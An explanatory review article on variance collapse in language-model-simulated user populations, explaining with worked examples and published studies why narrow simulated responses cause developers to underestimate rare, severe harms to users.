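# Variance Collapse in Simulated User Populations and the Underestimation of Rare, Severe Harms

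## What is a simulated population, and what does it mean for its variance to collapse?

A simulated population is a group of imagined people whose answers or behaviour come from a language model, the kind of text-predicting program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and researchers use these populations instead of real people because recruiting is slow and expensive, and testing an unproven product on customers can hurt them. Simulated people usually resemble one another more than real people do. This is called variance collapse, and it matters most for judging whether a product will badly harm a small number of its users.

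Suppose an assistant answers questions about losing weight with general tips on food and exercise. Its developer is considering having it give each user a daily calorie target instead, and wants to know how the change would affect users. A trial with real people would take months, and the target might be dangerous for some of them, so the developer tries both versions of the advice on 1,000 simulated people.

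### From persona to pooled result

The developer starts with 1,000 personas. A persona is a description of a person, such as a 34-year-old nurse who has two children, works night shifts and has failed three diets. A language model receives the description and answers or acts as that person. The details can come from census figures or survey records, or a model can invent them. Who belongs in the set depends on the question. Zhu, Hou and colleagues ran twelve such studies for industry partners, and they list five ways to compose a set in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026). One copies the proportions found in human data. The other four give equal numbers to the groups under comparison, oversample an important but uncommon group, spread the personas over many backgrounds, or include many people who will find the task hard. They warn that a set built to be balanced or difficult does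 not estimate how common anything is in the real population.

Each persona then goes into a prompt (the text the model reads before it responds), along with a situation and a question or task. The model may answer once, as in a survey, or hold a conversation, in which case it is a user simulator. For example, one model plays the nurse asking about her weight, the assistant under test replies, and the nurse asks again.

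The developer then scores the outcome, either by asking the persona how things stand a month later or by having another model read the conversation and judge it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model. Simulated teenagers and adults held 48,540 six-turn conversations with ten leading models, and the judge marked whether the assistant showed specified helpful behaviours and avoided specified harmful ones. These marks score the assistant's conduct, so what would have happened to the user afterwards still has to be inferred. A persona's own report is no firmer evidence, because a simulated nurse has not actually eaten less or slept badly, and her report is a model's guess at what such a person would say.

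Finally, the developer pools the scores and compares the two versions. Because the same personas meet both, differences in who took part cannot explain a difference between the averages. A developer can also keep the assistant fixed and vary the personas. In one study by Zhu and colleagues, each of 50 personas using a car assistant had a twin who differed only in volunteering travel preferences instead of waiting to be asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on the route, the assistant met the preferences of the twins who volunteered them 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on the model and the persona's travel priorities. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test with real drivers.

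### Survey respondents and stand-in users

The practice grew out of survey research. For *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) took thousands of participants in American political surveys and wrote a short first-person backstory for each from recorded traits such as age, race and politics. They gave the backstories to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". The simulated answers showed much the same links between background and opinion as the human ones, and the journal *Political Analysis* published the work in 2023. The practice has since become a business. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that investors valued one company in the field at $2 billion.

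The other main use is to play the users of an AI system in order to test or train it. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in suicidal, psychotic or manic states, as Axios reported in *Study* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make those users more lifelike. For training, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes drawing a persona, such as an impatient user, for each practice conversation, so that the assistant meets a wider range of behaviour. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of an assistant's advice before collecting feedback, so that the evaluator can see how things turned out. Anthropic, which funds outside tests of how AI affects wellbeing, calls simulated users "useful but imperfect"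 in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* and asks researchers to check them against real usage.

### Ten people and their simulated counterparts

Variance collapse occurs when a simulated population's responses vary less than those of the people it represents. The table below illustrates this with invented data. Ten people followed the new calorie advice for a month, then rated its effect on their lives from 0 (far worse) through 5 (no change) to 10 (far better). A model answered the same question using a persona of each person. The last column reassigns the model's ten answers to different people.

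| Person | Age | Real answer | Simulated answer | Simulated answers, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | under 40 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben | 40 or over | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 40 or over | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | under 40 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ema | 40 or over | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finn | under 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gita | 40 or over | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Hugo | under 40 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Ines | 40 or over | 7 | 6 | 7 |
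| Jan | under 40 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Mean | | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | | 2.11 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The standard deviation (SD) measures how far answers typically lie from their mean. The SD ratio, here 0.5, is the simulated SD divided by the human SD. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary too little, and a ratio above 1 means they vary too much. The 0.5 is invented, but it is similar to some measured ratios. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) found median ratios between 0.49 and 0.63 in three of four datasets and 0.99 in the fourth.

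Age explains nothing in this table. Both age groups average 5, yet Ana and Jan, who are both under 40, answer 1 and 8. Differences of this kind, among people who share a description, are the within-group spread. Real populations are less tidy, but on personality questionnaires too, people differ far more within demographic groups than between them. The variance of a population (the square of its SD) is the sum of two parts:

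total variance = variance between the groups' averages + average variance within the groups

Argyle and colleagues' method draws the backstories from a nationally representative survey, so each kind of person appears about as often as in the country's population. But the differences among people with the same backstory still have to come from the model. If the model produces nearly the same answer each time it is given the same backstory, the second part of the sum shrinks, however good the survey is.

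Even very different personas can produce the same answer. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), researchers had each simulated character make one choice, then pooled the choices. On a question of food preference, which has no correct answer, 96% of the choices fell on a single option. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, distinguish variety in the personas from variety in their behaviour and hold that only the second counts. Adding more personas does not help much either. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, increased the number from 50 to 1,100 and recovered little of the missing human range. A developer who replaces 1,000 simulated people with 100,000 mostly gets a more precise estimate of the same narrow population.

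### Counting answers and finding gaps

A standard deviation reduces the whole spread to one number, so researchers also calculate how many answers a population effectively uses. They use entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread across the options. If p is the share of people who choose an option, entropy is the sum of −p × ln p over all the options, and e raised to the entropy is the effective number of answers. It is 1 when everybody agrees and 10 when ten options are equally popular. In the table, the real people effectively use 6.6 answers and the simulated people 3.4. The simulated figure is below 5, even though five different numbers appear in that column, because six of the ten entries are a 5.

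Coverage is the share of the range of real human responses that a simulated population reaches, however rarely. The real people in the table gave seven different answers, and the simulation reaches five of them, missing the 1 and the 8.

Hardly any two people give exactly the same answers to a long questionnaire, so Xiao and colleagues draw a neighbourhood around each real person. Its radius is the distance to one of the nearest other real people, for instance the fifth nearest. Coverage is the share of neighbourhoods that contain at least one simulated person. This rule is lenient for unusual people, where rare harm lies, because their neighbours are distant and their neighbourhoods are therefore large. Ana's nearest neighbour is Ben, two points away, so a simulated answer of 3 would already count as covering her.

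A simulated population can also have wide spread but poor coverage. Of the eight models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her used more of the five-point answer scale than people did (4.5 options against 3.7, on a similar count) but reached only 6% of the human neighbourhoods. Its population varied mostly in ways that people do not. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults: a simulator may fail to show behaviours that real users show, and it may show behaviours that real users rarely do.

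Density matching is a stricter aim than coverage, because it requires each kind of response to be as common in the simulation as among people. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that stress tests should put coverage first. They say that rare users with extreme behaviour cause many of the critical failures, and that density matching gives these users little weight because they are so few. They add that a population with full coverage can be resampled later to fit any proportions. This is true, but resampling requires knowing the target proportions.

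### The average, the distribution and the individual

Ahn and colleagues define three levels at which a simulation can match people's answers to survey questions. The first is matching the average answer. The second is matching the distribution, so that the simulated answers also have the same spread and shape as human answers. The third is individual fidelity, where each simulated person differs from the average in the same way as the real person they represent.

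The last column of the table shows why the third level needs its own check. Shuffling the simulated answers leaves the mean at 5, the SD at 1.05, and each answer as common as before. But the answers no longer correspond to the people they were meant to simulate, so the correlation between real and simulated answers falls from 0.9 to 0. Hugo, who did well on the advice, now has the worst simulated score, while Ana appears unaffected. Even if the simulated answers had matched the human distribution perfectly, shuffling would have kept that match while still removing the link between answers and people.

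Actual simulations are much closer to the shuffled column than to the one before it. The table's correlation of 0.9, when squared, means that the predictions account for 81% of the variation between people. In the four datasets of Ahn and colleagues, the comparable figure for how well a model predicts each person's departure from the average ranges from 1.8% to 10.8%. In all four, predicting the human average for everyone was more accurate than using the model. Published checks seldom reveal this. Of 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents, 35 tested nothing beyond averages. Argyle and colleagues cautioned that matching the answers of groups does not mean the model can simulate a specific individual.

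To learn what share of users the calorie target would badly harm, the developer needs only a distribution whose lower end is accurate. To learn which users need protection, the developer also needs the harm to fall on the right simulated people, or the safeguards will go to users like Hugo, who don't need them.

### Why narrowness matters more for rare harm

Tail harm is severe harm that falls on a small share of users and barely changes the average. Suppose that a score of 2 or less counts as severe harm. Then one in ten real people is severely harmed and none of the simulated people are, although both groups have exactly the same average score. The averages match because the simulation is missing both low and high scores, and their effects on the average cancel out. They don't cancel out in a count of severely harmed people, because Jan's good month doesn't reduce the harm to Ana.

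Political polling shows the same pattern. The political scientist James Bisbee found that simulated respondents can give the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans accurately while missing the full range of views and the outliers, as Mother Jones reported in *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026). This is acceptable for a pollster who wants only the party averages.

The developer is in a worse position because a rare harm barely changes the average. If the calorie target lowers the score of one user in 1,000 by five points and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by 0.005, which nobody would notice even in a perfect simulation. So the developer has to look at the lowest scores directly, and a narrow population loses those first. The more extreme the threshold for harm, the larger the share of harmful cases a given narrowing tends to remove. If nobody among 1,000 simulated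 people falls below the threshold, the advice may be safe, or the simulation may contain nobody like Ana, and the developer can't tell which from the count alone.

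## How much narrower are simulated populations than real ones?

On most survey questions that researchers have checked, simulated answers spread about half to two-thirds as widely as human ones. In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT personas copied from 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. For each persona, ChatGPT rated feelings towards political parties, racial and religious groups, and other groups, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, all within one standard deviation, although that is a lenient test when one standard deviation is about 20 points. But ChatGPT's ratings varied much less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups.

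The simulation also exaggerated the differences between parties and understated the variation within them. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did. The gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other averaged 60 points among simulated partisans and 55 among real ones. The standard deviations were 16 and 31 respectively, an SD ratio of about 0.5. A researcher who used the simulated figures to plan a survey would have concluded that 33 partisans were enough to detect a change in this gap since 2012. With the human figures, the estimate would have been almost ten times as high.

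### Survey questions

Ahn and colleagues have since measured the SD ratio on hundreds of questions. The table shows their results by dataset, and its last column divides the effective number of simulated answers by the effective number of human answers.

| Dataset | Model | Questions | Median SD ratio | Questions with too little spread | Effective answers, simulated ÷ human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
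| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 133 | 0.63 | 94.7% | 0.70 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 0.58 | 83.7% | 0.57 |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on experiments | 556 | 0.49 | 92.4% | 0.49 |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 4 | 0.99 | 50.0% | 0.85 |

SocSci210 pools 210 social science experiments. Its median SD ratio of 0.49 slightly overstates the spread of simulated answers, because it excludes 28 outcomes on which every simulated person gave the same answer and the ratio is therefore zero.

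In the mega-study, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", which are personas made from a real person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, on topics ranging from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They report that the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes, and that the difference was statistically significant on 140 of them. The first row of the table comes from the same experiment. The Twin-2K-500 survey drew on the same pool of Americans, so the first two rows are not fully independent.

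The election survey is an exception, but the evidence for it is weak. Its ratio of 0.99 is the median of only four questions, on patriotism, party identification, political interest and ideology, and the simulated answers to two of them were still too narrow. The answers also come from GPT-3, the oldest model in the table, and post-training may have made later models' answers narrower. In the other three datasets the models ran at temperature zero, where a model always gives its most likely answer, so chance added no variety. Temperature cannot fully explain the narrowness, because Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for their count and still found too little spread almost everywhere. The choice of survey cannot explain it either, because ChatGPT's personas came from the same election survey and their feelings about the parties varied only half as much as they should have.

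The simulated answers also have the wrong shape. If a simulation only shrank the human distribution, a question with a long lower tail among people would keep a shorter lower tail. Ahn and colleagues checked this with skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is. They rescaled the human answers to each question to match the simulated mean and spread, then rounded them back onto the answer scale. In the mega-study, the skewness of the original human answers had a correlation of 0.75 with that of the rescaled answers, but only 0.40 with that of the simulated answers. In SocSci210 the correlations were 0.63 and −0.03, so there the simulated answers were no guide to which way the human answers to a question were skewed. The developer with the calorie target therefore cannot recover the badly harmed users by stretching the simulated scores to the human spread, because the long tail might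 be on the wrong side.

In any such comparison, the model may have read the survey results during training. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They built 1,271 personas from people who had answered a Baltimore survey in 2025, had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new for 2026, and publicly registered the results before the 2026 survey began. Then 1,161 residents answered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the answers averaged 0.06 in the simulation and 0.10 among residents, an SD ratio of about 0.77. This is a milder narrowing than in most of the table.

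Bafna and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could show which questions divide people most. It ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but the correlation for its ranking by variance was only 0.31. Two random halves of the residents agreed on the variance ranking at 0.92, so noise in the human data does not explain the low figure. The narrowing differs from question to question, so a developer cannot undo it by multiplying every simulated spread by the same factor.

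### Missing combinations of answers

A standard deviation measures the spread of answers to one question at a time, so a simulated population can have nearly human spread on every question and still lack many of the combinations of answers that real people give. Suppose the calorie target endangers mainly people who are both very disciplined and very anxious. A simulated population with many disciplined people and many anxious people, but hardly anyone who is both, would include few of the people at risk.

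Xiao and colleagues looked for such gaps with a 44-question personality questionnaire. Eight models answered it as 1,144 personas, each defined by 26 attributes such as age, occupation and hobbies. The researchers compared these answers with those of 2,058 Americans from the Twin-2K-500 survey, measuring coverage, clustering and dimensionality.

The clustering score compares the distance from a random point in the region the population occupies to the nearest persona with the distance from a persona to its nearest neighbour. If the personas are scattered at random, the two distances are about equal and the score is 0.5. If they bunch together, most random points are far from any persona and the score rises towards 1.

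Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent ways in which similar people differ. It depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the search radius around a person increases. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if everyone lies along a line, quadruples it on a flat surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d in d dimensions. Low dimensionality means that a few of a person's answers largely determine the rest. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the same fault in simulated philosophers, whose views on different questions correlate too strongly.

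| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Dimensions | Effective options used, of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
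| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.5 |

HER-32B shows why the extra measures are needed. It used nearly as many options per question as people did (3.6 against 3.7), yet it reached only 38% of the human neighbourhoods. Good coverage can also mislead, as with Qwen3-4B, which reached 80% of the neighbourhoods with about half the human number of dimensions. Xiao and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a drawing of a single curve winding through the human data. The curve touches 89% of the neighbourhoods, although the simulated people on it differ in only one way.

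By contrast, MiniMax-M2-Her's population clustered less than people and varied in more dimensions, but it had the lowest coverage of the eight models. This may be partly because much of its variety is noise. When the models wrote three self-introductions for each persona, only 17% of the variation in MiniMax-M2-Her's language came from differences between personas, and the rest came from differences between repeated attempts at the same persona.

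The models that followed persona descriptions more closely kept different types of persona distinct, but personas of the same type varied little. Each description stated whether the persona was high, neutral or low on each of five personality traits. With Qwen3-32B, the high and low groups differed by 13.7 within-group standard deviations, averaged over the traits, whereas human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5. This comparison overstates the difference from humans, because the personas were grouped by trait level, while ordinary human groups such as men and women contain people at every level of a trait. But two averages on a five-point scale can be at most 4 points apart, so the standard deviation within the persona groups must have been about 0.3 points or less.

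A model's rank on one task is a poor predictor of its rank on another. On the personality questionnaire, 84% of CoSER-Llama-8B's answers were a 3, the middle of the scale. On 131 moral scenarios, the same model used 4.3 of the five options, more than any other model. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage on the personality questionnaire, used only 1.2 options on the moral scenarios, and on 17 of them all 1,144 personas gave the same answer. So a developer who has checked a model on a personality test still has to check it on questions about diet and health.

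Simulating more people does little to fill these gaps. When Xiao and colleagues enlarged the samples, the samples of real people soon covered most of the human range, while the models' clustering scores moved further from 0.5 as new personas joined existing clusters.

The personas were invented and international, while the comparison group was American, so the two populations could differ for that reason alone. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide comparison group would be more varied and harder to cover. They also gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 Americans, and its answers still formed separate clusters, while the human answers formed one continuous cloud. A more serious limitation is that none of the eight models is a leading commercial one such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

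### Conversations

Mehri and colleagues tested commercial models in conversation, where a simulated user can vary in many more ways than on a five-point scale. They took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and AI assistants. A model extracted the user's goal from each conversation. Each of 24 user simulators then pursued these same goals with an assistant.

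To compare the real and simulated users, Mehri and colleagues used a model to describe each user's behaviour: what they asked for, how they responded, how much background they gave, their style, and the kinds of conversational move they made, such as informing or affirming. Software turned the descriptions into points in a common space and grouped them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. The researchers then compared how the real and simulated users were distributed over the clusters. Their main score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and rises as they differ more.

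No two samples of people are identical, so the researchers first measured how far real users differ from other real users with similar goals. The divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a divergence of 0.246, and GPT-5.4 and a simulator trained for the purpose scored almost the same. The worst, Qwen3.5-2B, scored 0.608. Writing was harder to simulate. UserLM-8b had the lowest divergence at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was second at 0.466, and Qwen3.5-2B was again the worst at 0.660.

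These scores combine missing behaviour with added behaviour, so they measure more than narrowness. Mehri and colleagues also calculated the two separately and found them about equal for most simulators. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.260 for missing behaviour and 0.256 for added behaviour. Its simulated users lacked some of the variety of real users but also varied in ways real users did not. MiniMax-M2-Her showed a similar pattern on the personality test.

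The simulators came closest to real users in what they requested and the background they gave, and were further off in style and conversational moves. This could matter for the calorie target, because a user with an eating disorder may ask for the same thing as everyone else and differ mainly in how she asks. A casual reading of simulated conversations can also falsely reassure a developer. When the researchers compared the raw text instead of the behaviour descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

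The clusters seem to capture real differences in behaviour. Fifteen people who saw three behaviour descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, picked the odd one out 87% of the time. But the simulators received a goal and no persona, so the test shows how they behave by default. A developer who adds personas, or combines simulators with different habits, may match real users more closely. Waiting for larger models looks less promising, because divergence fell consistently with size in only two of the model families, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter model came closer to real users than its 70-billion-parameter one.

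### Averages and treatment effects

The case for simulation rests on a different kind of test, in which models predict the results of experiments. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments with 105,165 American participants. In such experiments, some people see a message or other treatment and others do not, and the treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. GPT-4 simulated both groups. Across 476 treatments, its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which matched or beat human forecasters. Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* reported that the model did equally well on studies published after its training, so it had not simply memorised the results. *Nature* has since published the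 research, according to the economist Steve Bickley.

This is a strong result, and it is compatible with severe variance collapse, because narrowing that leaves two averages unchanged also leaves the difference between them unchanged. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so a model that predicted every effect at double its true size would still have a correlation of 1. GPT-4's predictions did tend to be too large, which Bafna and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of such simulations. This hardly matters for choosing the more persuasive of two messages.

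The developer of the diet assistant also needs to know how the effect differs between users, which simulations predict less well. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which is broadly favourable to the practice, notes that GPT-4's correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in how a treatment affects groups such as men and women. Those groups are large and labelled, whereas users at risk from a calorie target are fewer and often unlabelled.

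Simulated averages match the order of human averages better than their values. In the mega-study, questions with higher human averages tended to have higher simulated averages, with a correlation of 0.77. But the two averages for the same question differed by 0.35 human standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error a researcher would make by asking only ten people.

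### Fidelity scores and spread

Published evaluations often summarize a simulation with a single number, and the usual numbers are insensitive to lost variance. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* demonstrates this with a score from 0 to 100, calculated as 100 minus the percentage of answers that would have to move to another option for the simulated distribution to match the human one. The study tested the score by distorting a known human distribution in controlled ways. A mildly compressed version scored 88, which looks excellent, although its SD ratio was 0.89. The score depends on how many answers are misplaced, not on how far or in which direction they moved, so ten people whose answers drift towards the middle lower the score as much as ten whose answers drift apart. The study therefore always reports the SD ratio separately.

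Scores based on individual accuracy can be even more lenient. Peng and colleagues measured how far each twin's answer was from the real person's, as a share of the answer scale, and subtracted the average from 1. The twins scored 0.748, while random answers scored 0.629. The score can even favour a population with no spread. In the table of ten dieters, a simulation that answered 5 for everybody would be off by 1.6 points on average and would score 0.84. Ahn and colleagues calculated that, on a 0–100 version of this measure, the average human answer scored 76.9 in the mega-study and the twins scored 75.8.

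Comparing averages can also hide errors in the distribution. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated an unpublished 2010 experiment on how many packets of instant noodles Korean shoppers would buy under different conditions. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well. But every model, including some with accurate averages, was further from the human distribution of purchases than a baseline that repeated the overall human distribution for every condition.

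Reporting the SD ratio beside a fidelity score would expose most of the narrowing described above, but not the loss of a very small group. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 users have scores averaging 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and that the calorie target lowers the other ten users' scores to 0. A simulation that gets the 990 exactly right but gives the other ten a score of 5 leaves out the ten people the advice harmed most, yet it still has a fidelity of 99 out of 100 and an SD ratio of 0.97.

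## Why do simulated people answer so much alike?

Simulated people give similar answers for several reasons, one of which would apply even to a model with perfect knowledge of human opinion. A persona leaves out most of what shapes a person's answers. If the model fills that gap with its best guess, it gives the same answer for everyone who fits the description.

### Best guesses vary less than people do

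The loss follows from the law of total variance, which is the earlier sum of between-group and within-group variance, written here for personas. If Y is a person's answer and X is their persona, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

E[Y | X] is the average answer of all the real people who fit persona X. It is also the best guess, in the sense that no other guess has a smaller average squared error. The first term on the right measures how much these averages differ from persona to persona, and the second measures the within-group spread. A model that always gives the best guess keeps the first term and loses the second. If R² is the share of the variance that the persona explains, then

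SD ratio = √(Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)) = √R²

A persona that explains 10% of the variance in an answer produces an SD ratio of √0.10, or about 0.32. It would have to explain 81% to produce a ratio of 0.9.

Statisticians know this fault from filling gaps in data. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people in a survey leave out their income, and a researcher fills in the average income of people with the same age and job. The overall average may be right, but none of the 300 invented incomes will be unusually low or high for the person's age and job. The usual remedy is to add a random amount to each guess, about as large as the income differences that age and job don't explain. In a simulated population every answer is invented, so the random part matters even more.

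This arithmetic is certain, but it can't be the whole explanation, because models don't only give best guesses. In Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the simulated answers explained at most 10.8% of the variation between people. Best guesses of that accuracy would have an SD ratio of at most 0.33, but the measured medians were all 0.49 or higher. Simulated answers vary less than human ones but more than best guesses of the same accuracy would, so some of their variation must be error.

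A language model could supply the random part itself, because it calculates a probability for every possible answer and can draw from them. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out that a short description fits many people, so two runs of the same persona may contradict each other on anything the description leaves open. The researchers don't count such contradictions as errors. But random draws restore human variety only if the model's probabilities resemble human frequencies, and post-training changes those probabilities.

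### Post-training favours typical, agreeable text

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Training penalises it for giving a low probability to what a writer actually wrote, so it does best by matching how often people write each thing. Kang and colleagues describe the result as a mixture of speakers. In effect, the model picks a kind of person who fits the text so far, then continues the text as that person would.

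Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. People or other models score its replies, and training shifts probability towards the replies that score well. In the standard method, which also penalises the model for straying from its starting point, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of that penalty. Suppose a base model would write a warm reply 50% of the time, a neutral one 30% and a curt one 20%. If the warm reply's score is high enough to give it four times the weight of the other two, the shares become 80%, 12% and 8%.

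Raters' tastes can narrow the range even when all the replies are equally good. People tend to like familiar text, which a base model already gives a high probability. If raters add a bonus proportional to the logarithm of that probability, the formula raises each old probability to a power above 1. With a power of 2, the curt reply falls from 20% to about 11%. Rare replies shrink by a much larger factor. If 99 writers in 100 would give one reply and the last would give another, squaring reduces the rare reply's share from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

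GPT-4's behaviour looks similar in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Wu and colleagues show that GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices (33, 50 and 66) but chose less popular numbers much less often than people did.

Kang and colleagues tested whether post-training is responsible by comparing seven base models with their post-trained versions. The models wrote the next user message in conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI assistants and travel planning, with eight attempts at each message. In every pair, the base model's attempts on the Reddit threads varied more than the post-trained model's. Since all eight attempts continued the same conversation, this measures something close to the within-group spread.

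The researchers also scored how closely the messages as a whole matched human ones, on a scale where 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. On three of the collections, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the post-trained models scored substantially lower. Post-training also made most models less like people in the kinds of conversational moves they made, such as informing or requesting, but it brought the Qwen2.5 models slightly closer.

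In the travel-planning conversations, each user had a private list of preferences, and an annotating model counted how many of them each message expressed. Real users averaged 0.9 per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, the real user and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model answered the question, then immediately asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. A simulated dieter with an eating disorder might disclose it just as readily, while a real one might never mention it.

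Part of this difference may come from the prompts. The base models continued the conversation, while the post-trained models were told to simulate the user. But most developers use post-trained models this way, and the models often don't follow the instruction. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), assistants told to play a user returned to the assistant's role in 20% to 60% of conversations. Models trained to write as users stayed in the role in 91% to 98%.

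Even when simulated users stay in role, they tend to be too nice. Mehri and colleagues found that in conversations about coding, users simulated by Gemini 3.1 Pro greeted, thanked and praised the assistant too much, and too rarely wrote the terse, commanding messages that many real users send. Models from different companies also produce similar users. In 30% of 552 comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, while every simulator's divergence from real users was at least 0.246.

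In the Berkeley doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) concludes that telling an assistant to role-play a user is the wrong method. An assistant trained to be helpful and safe will write its version of what a user should say, when the task is to predict what users actually say. On this view, many published simulation failures come from using assistants, and researchers have wrongly blamed language models in general. The dissertation and the paper by Kang and colleagues share their main experiments, so they aren't independent evidence. Base models have their own faults. They wander off topic, and in a long conversation they can lose track of what the speaker wanted.

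The one direct test by another group found a much smaller effect. Mehri and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-4B with its base version on writing tasks. The post-trained model diverged from real users by 0.609, and the base version by 0.557. Two samples of real users diverge by 0.020, so using the base version closed only about 9% of the gap. The researchers call this result preliminary because it covers one pair of models and one task. The base version also had to work from written instructions, which base models follow less reliably, so the test may understate how closely it can match real users.

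Wu and colleagues attribute the similarity to an earlier stage, prediction training, which they say rewards mainstream expressions and suppresses marginal ones. They don't test this claim, and in its simple form it seems wrong, because a model that gave rare statements less probability than their share of the text would incur a higher loss whenever one occurred. But a view's share of internet text can differ greatly from its share of the population, and a base model can learn only its share of the text.

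The evidence that post-training makes simulated conversation more uniform is therefore fairly good, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is weaker for survey answers. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models and call post-training a plausible but unproven cause of the collapse they measured. None of these comparisons separates the effect of raters' preference for familiar text from the effects of the rest of post-training.

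### Models use only part of the persona

A persona can list dozens of attributes when only a few of them affect the answers. Xiao and colleagues checked which of five attributes their personas mentioned when introducing themselves. On average across eight models, 89% of introductions mentioned gender and 86% mentioned country, but only 57% mentioned politics, 30% age and 23% social class. The study had no human comparison, and real people seldom mention their class either, so the low figure for class is weak evidence that the models ignored it.

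Political opinions are a better test because the real answers are available. In an early draft of *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 Americans and asked each simulated person about 30 policies. The models relied heavily on party and used other characteristics much less accurately. GPT-3.5's estimates of support for a policy were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the whole sample, but by 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The overall error can be smaller than every group's error only if the groups' errors partly cancel, as they would if the simulated Democrats were too liberal and the simulated Republicans too conservative.

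Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do worse on rarer groups such as Black Republicans. The GPT-3.5 figures only partly support this. The error for Black Republicans was 27 points, slightly lower than for Republicans as a whole, but the error for Black Democrats was larger than for White Democrats (21 points against 17).

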